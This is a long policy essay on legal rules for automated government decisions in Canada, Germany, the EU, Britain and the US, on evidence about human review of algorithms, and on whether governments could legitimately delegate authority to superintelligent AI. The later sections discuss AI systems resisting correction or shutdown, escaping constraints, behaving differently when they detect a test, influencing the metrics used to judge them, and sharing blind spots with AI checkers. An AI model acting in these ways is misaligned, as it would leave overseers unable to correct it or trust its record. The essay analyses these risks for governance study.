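Albania named an AI minister before settling which institution would be liable for the minister's errors. Several other governments have general rules on what an agency must do before software may decide about people. Canada's rules, among the most detailed, base the required safeguards on how much a wrong decision could harm someone and how hard it would be to undo, but they set no limit on how often a system may be wrong.

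### Canada's scored assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a senior official to publish an impact assessment before a federal department starts using an automated system to make or support decisions about clients. The directive covers software that writes a summary for an officer to read before ruling on a claim, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

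The guide exempts software that only does calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age. This avoids a lot of pointless paperwork, but it relies on departments to notice when a calculation replaces a judgment. For example, Robodebt's officials could have called dividing by 26 a calculation. Canada's tax agency is also exempt, because of the statute that governs it.

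The assessment is a questionnaire, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.
2. It answers 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points.
3. If it earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points, it deducts 15 percent from its risk score.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.

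The table combines the current score bands with the main requirements in the 2023 text of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
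| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal |
| Final decision | System alone | System alone | A person | A person |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

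Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. A 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have required notice at every level and made departments record complaints and any times staff overrode the system.

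### A benefit system near the boundary

Suppose a Canadian department wants a system to decide claims like the delivery driver's. It would read his payslips and his employer's letters, work out his income, and grant or refuse a monthly payment. The department might score it like this:

| Risk area | Maximum | Imagined score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
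| Type of decision | 8 | 1 |
| Impact on people | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 35 |
| Total | 169 | 90 |

A score of 90 is 53 percent of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III, so an officer would have to make the final decision on the driver's claim. Earning 61 safeguard points would not change this, but 62 would put the department past the 80 percent mark and lower the system's score to 76.5, or 45 percent. The system would then be in Level II and could refuse the claim on its own.

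Rewarding safeguards makes some sense, but many of the points are for having a process, such as a log of overrides, whether or not it catches errors. The points for risk also involve judgment, because the Treasury Board's staff set them by deciding how significant each question is compared with the others, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* explains.

Reversibility affects the score much less than the descriptions of the levels suggest. Even if a department gave the worst answer to every question about the decision and its impact, those answers would add only 60 points, or 36 percent of the maximum. A system with irreversible effects would then be in Level II and could decide without a person, unless the other areas added about 26 points. A safer design would let one answer set a minimum level, so that any decision with irreversible effects required at least the safeguards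 of Level III.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that has never studied how wrongful refusals affect people could therefore score lower than one that has studied this and found lasting harm.

### A real assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a machine-learning model for unemployment benefits. New information about old claims leads to roughly 300,000 recalculations a year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the cases with no expected change and give the rest to officers. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the model scored 30 points, which placed it in Level I.

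Employment and Social Development Canada reported that a model was 90 percent accurate in recognising claims that need no change. Suppose there are 100,000 old claims, of which 80,000 need no change. The figure could mean that the model recognises 72,000 of those 80,000, in which case it does not measure how the model treats the other 20,000, some of which belong to people who were underpaid. It could also mean that 90 percent of the claims the model closes need no change, in which case closing 80,000 would leave 8,000 mistakes. A useful standard would have required the department to report how many underpaid people the model missed.

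The department promised random checks by staff and said officers would do the recalculation if a client asked about the file. But Level I required no notice, so an underpaid person might have no reason to ask. In the assessment, the department used the same two sentences about reducing the backlog to answer six different questions, including why the impact on people's rights would be small. Publishing the assessment lets outsiders notice this, but the department seems to have learned little from answering those questions.

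### Germany's limit on discretion

In Germany, an agency may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. This rule is section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. An agency has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, such as whether to close a restaurant that broke a hygiene rule. It has a margin of judgment when courts accept its evaluation within limits, as they do with exam grades. A vague legal term like "reasonable" does not clearly rule out automation, because German courts decide for themselves what most such terms mean.

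Requiring legal permission means that someone with lawmaking power must approve the delegation. This fits Dahl and Viehoff's view that citizens or their representatives should choose the ends and leave only subordinate questions to experts. But the limit on discretion does not depend on how well anyone decides. It would bar a system that used discretion much better than officials do, and would allow an error-prone system that only calculates, once a regulation permitted it.

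The driver's claim would probably fall under a separate German rule for social benefits, which allows full automation whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Both laws also require the agency to consider relevant facts a person reports that the automatic process would miss. If the driver wrote that his March pay included a one-off fuel refund, the agency would have to consider it even though its form had no box for it. German tax law also requires tax offices to choose enough returns at random for officials to examine thoroughly, which can reveal mistakes that nobody has complained about.

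### European and British rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision, as Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance* explains. Governments mostly rely on the third. The authorising law must include suitable safeguards, so much of the protection depends on what each national legislature writes.

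Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency might try to avoid it by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a person's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency whose officials nearly always follow a score could come under Article 22 even though an official signs each refusal. To tell whether it does, the agency would need to know how often its staff depart from the score.

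The court considered what explanation people are owed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to see the information and weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

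Britain kept the EU's rule after Brexit and then loosened it. FSP's *UK data protection reform and maintaining adequacy* says the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make automated decisions in more circumstances, provided they tell people, hear their side, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Limits remain tighter for sensitive data, so a British agency could automate the driver's earnings claim more easily than a disability claim that depends on medical records. Ministers may also define "meaningful" human involvement through secondary legislation, which Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for. That gives ministers a good deal of control over how far agencies, including their own, can automate.

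### Duties that have not started and duties that can be withdrawn

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Such systems will need risk management, good data, logs and human oversight, and public bodies will have to assess their effects on people's rights. These duties don't apply yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU approved a delay until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, 2026), and the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal in July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Other parts of the Act already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

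*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House budget office, sets rules for American federal agencies. The rules treat AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. The agency must test it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff and offer people an appeal. After April 3, 2026, agencies had to stop using high-impact AI that did not comply, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The rules do not bind states, so Nevada's appeals tool and Michigan's fraud software would fall outside them. They replaced a 2024 memorandum from the previous administration, and a president can replace them again without asking Congress.

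### Why none of them sets an error rate

None of these laws specifies a minimum accuracy for an automated decision. The AI Act comes closest, because it will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and make suppliers declare how accurate their systems are. Canada's 2023 text required tests for bias, and the 2024 draft added tests for accuracy but set no passing mark. Specific numbers appear only in narrower documents, such as the 90 percent in Nevada's contract and the 95 percent agreement in Utah's rules for prescribing.

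A general law covers very different decisions, and no single accuracy figure would suit all of them. Many decisions also have no known correct answer to measure against. Courts ask whether the agency treated the individual claimant lawfully, and a statute that accepted 95 percent accuracy could look like permission to treat one claimant in 20 unlawfully. Judges can also check procedures more easily than accuracy, as is true when people make the decisions.

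These reasons justify leaving a universal number out of the law, but not leaving out numbers altogether. Legislatures already set error limits for human agencies. American states check random samples of cases in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, and a 2025 law provides for states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more to pay part of the cost of benefits from fiscal year 2028. This rate can mislead because it counts overpayments and underpayments but leaves out wrongful refusals, which states report separately. A state could improve its rate by demanding more documents and turning away people who are entitled to help.

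A law could instead require each agency to set its own error limits before launch, with separate limits for wrongful refusals and overpayments, and to suspend the system if a random sample shows that it has exceeded them. Canada already has part of this. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions about a programme's current performance and how the system will change it. The answers could serve as a baseline, but a department could report only processing times and leave out mistakes.

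### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Where these laws address errors, they often rely on a person to catch them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some ban decisions made solely by machines, some require that staff be free to override the software, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart. The bail judges whose overrides raised misconduct are an example.

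In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen had people recruited online predict defendants' behaviour with help from a risk score. The participants predicted less accurately than the score even when they could see it, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own. The score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. The participants were not trained judges, so the experiment is better evidence about untrained reviewers than about courts.

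Some arithmetic shows why correcting a fairly good system is difficult. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40 percent of the errors fixes 20. If she also overturns 3 percent of the 950 correct decisions, she adds about 29 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 59. To reduce the total at a 5 percent error rate, the share of errors she corrects has to be more than 19 times the share of correct decisions she overturns. At a 1 percent error rate, it has to be more than 99 times. As systems improve, a reviewer therefore has to become much more discerning to reduce the number of errors.

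Green also objects that the promise of a human reviewer leads officials and the public to accept algorithms they would otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who signed off on the decision, not on the managers who bought the software or the company that sold it.

He proposes a two-stage process. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval. In the case of the benefit the driver claimed, the agency might have officers review a set of claims containing known errors, publish how many errors they caught and how many correct decisions they wrongly changed, and then put the plan to elected representatives.

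Canada's directive partly resembles this. It requires a published justification and, from Level II, a published expert review, but approval comes from inside government. At Level IV the Treasury Board decides, which makes elected ministers responsible, but nobody has to ask parliament or benefit recipients. Amsterdam's experience suggests the public stage would matter, because benefit recipients there objected to a model that the city's expert reviewers had approved.

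### What defenders of human review reply

One reply is that people sometimes catch mistakes, especially when they have information the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that reviewers always defer. It also fits the bail research, in which the judges who did worse than the score usually had only the written report.

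Regulators have tried to describe the conditions for effective human review. In guidance from July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). That September, the European Data Protection Supervisor published a report on common mistaken assumptions about oversight and ways to make it effective, summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Green could accept all of this guidance and still ask each agency to prove that its own reviewers meet those conditions.

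Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve people. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also be there to justify a decision, protect someone's dignity, take responsibility or keep things going when the system fails. They want lawmakers to state which of these jobs the person is meant to do, because each needs different skills and powers. An officer who explains a refusal to the driver may be worth having even if she corrects no errors, but an agency that keeps her for that reason shouldn't count her as a safeguard against them.

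The objection to Green's own proposal is mostly practical. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada's first federal AI register lists 409 systems, and holding a public debate about each would be exhausting. Many of them don't decide anything about individuals, so a government could reserve the full process for systems that can refuse people something important.

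The arithmetic above also suggests that a reviewer who adds errors by checking every claim could reduce them by checking only contested refusals. People who were wrongly refused know facts about their own lives and have a strong reason to complain. Suppose 100 people contest their refusals and 30 of them are right. The same reviewer would correct 12 of the 30 errors and wrongly overturn about 2 of the 70 correct refusals, so total errors would fall from 30 to about 20. This depends on people being able to contest decisions, and most of the accused in Michigan did not contest theirs.

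### What a usable right to contest needs

Long before AI, the US Supreme Court worked out much of what a fair challenge requires. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) it held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. The state had to give timely notice with detailed reasons, let them answer the evidence, and provide an impartial decision-maker. The ruling protects people who already receive a benefit and doesn't settle what a new applicant like the driver is owed, but he would need much the same things:

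- **Notice.** He has to know that the agency made a decision and that software was involved. A public register isn't a substitute. Das and colleagues argue that Canada's offers "visibility without contestability", because its entries describe what the tools do and say little about the staff who use them or the uncertainty in their results.
- **Reasons.** "Income too high" gives him nothing to answer. "We counted C$2,900 for March, and you would have qualified with C$2,400 or less" tells him which payslip to check. This is the kind of explanation the court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.
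- **Access to the record.** He needs the documents and figures the system used, and the agency needs to know which version decided his claim. The Canadian unemployment model kept a record of versions but could not produce reasons for its outputs.
- **A reviewer with power.** She must be able to look at new evidence and change the result without asking the team that runs the software. If she sees only the system's summary of his file, she may repeat its mistake.
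- **Deadlines.** The driver needs enough time to get a letter from his employer, and the agency needs a date by which it must answer. If the agency misses the date, it could pay him provisionally until it decides. That would cost something when he turns out to be ineligible, but it would give the agency a reason to hurry.
- **A remedy.** The agency should pay what it owes, correct the figure so that the system doesn't refuse him again next month, and search for other claims with the same fault.

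The Canadian draft would require that ways to challenge a decision be "timely, effective, and easy to access". That is a good aim, but a department could nominally meet the requirement by offering a web form. Departments should also measure how many wrongly refused people get their money.

The six parts depend on one another, because a wrongly refused person who fails at any of them gets no remedy. If four in five people got past each part, about 26 percent would get a remedy. Making the explanations perfect while the other five parts stayed the same would raise that to 33 percent.

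## Handing decisions to AI that people cannot check

A right to contest a decision is useful only if someone can recognise a mistake. A reviewer can compare the delivery driver's payslips with the income figure the system used. In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. This is a much harder case because people might be unable to recognise such systems' mistakes.

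### The dispute of November 2026

The argument became public on November 25, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, the article described a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. It also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

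Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He opposes AI governing society, but said that giving it more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting.

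The two accounts differ over what Amodei believes. Axios attributed the consensus to some employees, without saying how many. But it also reported that Amodei and others think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably do things like preventing disasters better than any person. Amodei denied wanting AI to govern, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks. One of those remarks is hard to describe as being about a task. In a 2024 essay, he suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

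Other executives objected to the general idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Neither Wang's remark nor Altman's specifies which decisions people should keep.

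Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the AI industry already expects AI to take increasing control of governments and companies. He says people share this "silent consensus" because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Even if their prediction is right, it doesn't justify delegating public decisions to AI.

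On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails he wants in an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
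- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail requires that people be able to assess an AI system and withdraw the decisions delegated to it. It is doubtful that anyone can guarantee this for future systems. Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the government's AI Security Institute, which warned, with considerable uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global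 action*, 2026).

### When a task is also an act of government

Amodei's distinction is useful, but some tasks fall on both sides of it. Suppose a government considers letting an AI operate a dam above a city. On most days, the job is to adjust the gates to keep the reservoir at the right level. In an extreme storm, the operator may have to release water that destroys the homes in a village of 300 people, because holding it back might cause the dam to overflow into the city.

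An AI could handle the whole task of operating the dam. But flooding the village is also an act of government, since it sacrifices some people's property for other people's safety. A legislature could make part of the choice in advance, for example by ordering the release whenever the chance of an overflow exceeds 5 percent and promising the villagers compensation. The AI would then only estimate that chance, and Dahl would let experts make this kind of subordinate decision.

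A much more capable system might not fit such a rule. It might advise opening the gates ten days before any forecast shows a storm, for reasons no engineer can follow. The officials would have to trust it or give up whatever advantage it has.

### Rost's six conditions

Rost examines whether any government could give authority to an AI system that people cannot check and still govern legitimately. The paper sets six necessary conditions and applies each to an existing institution, then to an imagined superintelligent AI.

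The imagined AI has a limited role set by a constitution, such as checking compliance with treaties. Governments keep all their other powers. People can override, suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and have to renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI tries to do its job, so the problems below would remain even if its developers had given it the right goal.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | Rost's finding for the AI |
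|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A justification for its authority that citizens can assess | COMPAS risk scores in sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to an overseer, and consequences for bad work | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
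| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and direct what it does | European Commission | Fails, but needs new theory |
| Limited scope | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | EU law-making | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Government still works if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

The existing institutions do not fully meet these conditions either. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU law on collective action, such as strikes, went beyond what the EU needed to do. The Commission had to review the proposal but could legally have gone ahead with it. It withdrew the proposal, but said this was because the proposal lacked political support. If each condition is necessary, the EU arguably fails too, so it makes more sense to ask how well an institution meets each one.

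The Roman dictator is a more encouraging example. In an emergency, the Senate could give one man full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that this worked because a dictator belonged to a society that expected him to give the power back and could punish him if he didn't.

A superintelligent AI might be able to resist correction. Rost considers three ways to prevent this. Developers could make the AI truly willing to accept correction, but that is part of the unsolved problem of giving it the right goals. They could build it so that it cannot escape its constraints however capable it is, but nobody has shown how to do this. Or they could make it too weak to resist, but then it would not be the superintelligent AI Rost has in mind. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a capable AI might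 decide for itself that keeping people's trust is the best way to do its work, though a government could hardly rely on this.

Better institutions might repair two of the four failures that Rost calls structural. One is the failure to keep the AI's role limited. After the dam's AI had performed well for a few years, the legislature might also let it order evacuations. During a storm, the AI might close roads without permission, and officials might approve this afterwards because it worked. It might then start deciding where people can build, since buildings affect flooding. Rost suggests strict constitutional limits, emergency procedures written in advance, and an independent body to rule on where the AI's authority ends.

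The other repairable failure is a lack of resilience. If one AI runs everything, one fault can affect everything. Several systems with different objectives could check one another, although they would lose some of the coordination of a single system.

The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of its reasoning and still be unable to follow it. COMPAS was opaque because its developer kept the method secret. Disclosure could have solved that, but it wouldn't help with reasoning that is beyond any human mind. Under Pettit's theory of non-domination, the remedy for an institution with too much uncontrolled power is to reform it, but no reform would close the gap in ability between the AI and the people overseeing it.

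### Why the checks fail together

A central bank may explain a decision badly, but legislators can still question its governors and eventually replace them. A weakness in one check leaves the others in place. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together when nobody can evaluate what the decision-maker does, because citizens cannot assess its justifications, legislators cannot tell whether its answers are good, and an affected person cannot show that it was wrong.

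If three checks each miss one bad decision in five, and their misses are independent, only one bad decision in 125 will get past all three. But if all three rely on the same engineers to understand the dam's AI, and those engineers cannot understand one bad decision in five, all three will miss that same fifth. A fourth check that relies on the same engineers would not help.

Rost classes accountability as a problem that technical progress might solve, but concedes that this label may understate how serious the shared failure is. Better tools for interpreting AI would help all three checks if the problem is opacity, but might help none if the problem is incomprehensibility.

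### Whether authority needs comparable minds

Rost concludes that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. One objection is that the conditions come from democratic theory, so an AI defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail them. Rost replies that the conditions give varied results for existing institutions, which a rigged framework would not.

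This reply only partly succeeds. Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so it is close to true by definition that these checks fail under a radical gap. The definition doesn't specify which systems, doing which jobs, would put people in that position.

Being much more capable than people does not by itself justify giving an AI system decisions they cannot check, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently. A mathematician who could never have found such a proof can still verify it. These proofs are a counterexample to Rost's argument that an AI restricted to reasoning people can follow would lose its advantage, because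 much of that advantage can lie in searching for the answer.

The same could be true of the dam. An AI might compare millions of schedules for opening the gates and propose one that nobody would have thought of. Engineers could then test that schedule in their own model of the river without knowing how the AI found it, provided the AI did not build the model and cannot change it.

This kind of check works only for part of the decision. The river model can predict which homes will flood, but neither it nor a proof can settle whether saving the city justifies destroying the village. The theory that authority needs comparable minds is therefore much more convincing for choices between goals, and for decisions whose effects take decades to appear, than for calculations that other people can repeat.

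Comparable minds are not a guarantee of control either. Robodebt's averaging was easy to understand, and it still lasted for years.

An instrumentalist could answer, with some support from Raz's theory, that only results matter. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI government. But someone has to measure the results, and perhaps only a very capable AI could tell whether the measures capture what people care about. Suppose officials judge the dam's AI by the number of homes flooded. The AI could score well by repeatedly releasing water onto farmland, and the officials might not learn for years that this had ruined the soil. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can assess outcomes, which would exclude many of the largest political decisions.

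### How a good record can mislead

According to Mills, proponents of delegation often point to driverless cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less. The argument is fairly strong for cars because they make many trips, crashes are easy to see, and human drivers provide a baseline. Few of these advantages apply to decisions a government makes once in a generation.

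Suppose a storm severe enough to threaten the village comes once every 20 years. If the AI had handled the last three such storms perfectly, its error rate could still be as high as 63 percent under the formula behind the 3/n rule. Observing 300 such storms would take 6,000 years. The AI might also have made 20,000 routine gate adjustments without a mistake, but those are evidence about ordinary days. Like AI weather models, it could perform well on average but poorly in extreme conditions.

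Pooling evidence from other dams would help. If 200 dams used the same system, they might together face about ten severe storms a year. But dams differ, and one large storm can hit several at once. Other decisions, such as how to respond to a new pandemic or a possible nuclear attack, are rare for every government, and the circumstances differ each time.

The government could instead test the AI on thousands of simulated storms, including some worse than any on record. The results would be only as good as the simulation. If its designers had not thought of a landslide blocking the river, the AI could pass every test without facing one. A system may also behave differently when it detects a test, so even a large and realistic test may not show how it will act in use.

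Even after a real storm, nobody may know whether the AI decided well. If the AI floods the village and the city stays dry, the dam might have held anyway. This is much like the selective labels problem in bail decisions. An AI that flooded the village far too readily would have a perfect record of protecting the city. Rost expects this problem to grow with a system's power, because a system that changes more of the world leaves less of it unchanged for comparison. A very capable system could also anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it.

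### Tasks with answers and tasks without them

AI's record so far comes mostly from work that people can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

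METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found a similar gap in November 2026. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress has been very fast on tasks with clear answers, where METR's original measure showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months.

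Training explains part of the gap. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding success, which works well when a computer can immediately check whether a program runs or a proof is valid. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm, as with many public decisions. A benefits agency can check a sum at once, but it may take ten years to learn whether a new housing policy kept families out of poverty, and people may still disagree about whether it was worth the cost.

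AI's achievements in mathematics and programming are therefore weak evidence that it would govern well. The gap between its abilities in those fields and in government may close, but it could become harder to tell when it has. Expert reviewers are a good standard while they are better than the AI at the task. If an AI proposed a housing policy whose advantages no expert could recognise, the experts might reject that as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities METR tests for are already getting harder to measure.

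### The case for delegating anyway

Waiting for proof also has drawbacks, and some decisions can't wait for a person. Burnham told the committee that the speed and nature of a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI. He said Britain's cyber security centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A defence that needs an official's approval may be useless against an attack that can spread in seconds.

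Speed is a good reason to let an AI disconnect a server, since staff can reconnect it an hour later and the department can decide in advance which servers the AI may disconnect. Speed doesn't justify letting an AI set benefit rates, because parliament can take a month to set them without causing harm. A decision about a dam is harder to delegate than either of these, because it may be urgent and nobody can undo it.

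Human error is a stronger argument for delegating control of the dam. Suppose officials misjudge 30 percent of severe storms. Engineers think there is an 80 percent chance that the AI would misjudge only 10 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw and would misjudge 60 percent. On average it would misjudge 20 percent, so a government that refused to use it until the doubt was gone would probably cause more harm than it prevented. Kapoor and colleagues similarly criticize resistance to driverless cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

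If the same AI runs all 200 dams, the average is still 20 percent, but there is a one-in-five chance that a flawed system mishandles most severe storms across the whole country. The government could start with a few dams and keep trained operators at all of them, so that it could withdraw the system after the first failures. This would bring less benefit at first, but it would limit dependence on the system.

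Another argument is that rivals will delegate if a government doesn't. Amodei has said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. Suppose two countries each face a 10 percent risk of military disaster while people control the weapons on both sides. If only one country hands control to AI, its own risk falls by 5 percentage points and its rival's rises by 10. Each country that hands over control also adds 4 points to both countries' risk, because the weapons might start a war by accident. The table shows the first country's risk.

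| | Rival keeps people in control | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First country keeps people in control | 10% | 24% |
| First country delegates | 9% | 18% |

Whatever the rival does, the first country is safer if it delegates. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate and end up with a risk of 18 percent, instead of the 10 percent they would have if neither did. If each side can check whether the other delegates, the argument supports an agreement not to delegate at least as strongly as it supports delegating. The argument also depends on the numbers. If accidents added 6 points instead of 4, a country whose rival did not delegate would be safer not delegating either.

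The most promising argument is that AI can help people check AI. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly succeeded in overseeing stronger models. Taylor, who heads an AI company, calls for public testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. A second AI could examine every gate schedule that the dam's AI proposes and explain any danger in terms engineers can verify.

How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the dam's AI makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of its proposals and the checker normally catches 90 percent of them. Serious mistakes would then get through in 0.2 percent of proposals. If half of the mistakes come from a blind spot that both systems share, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the checker misses all of those and the figure rises to 1.1 percent. Engineers can look for shared blind spots by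 inserting errors into proposals. But they can insert only errors they understand, and the checker is most needed for the ones they don't. METR's finding that models could not design useful tests is another reason not to rely on AI to check proposals yet.

The writer Scott Alexander would go much further than any of these arguments. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what is good for them, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that it is unclear how anyone could determine this, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent. Even if the builders were right about the AI, they would be making the choice for everyone else. It might also be the last such choice, because people could take back control only if the AI let them.
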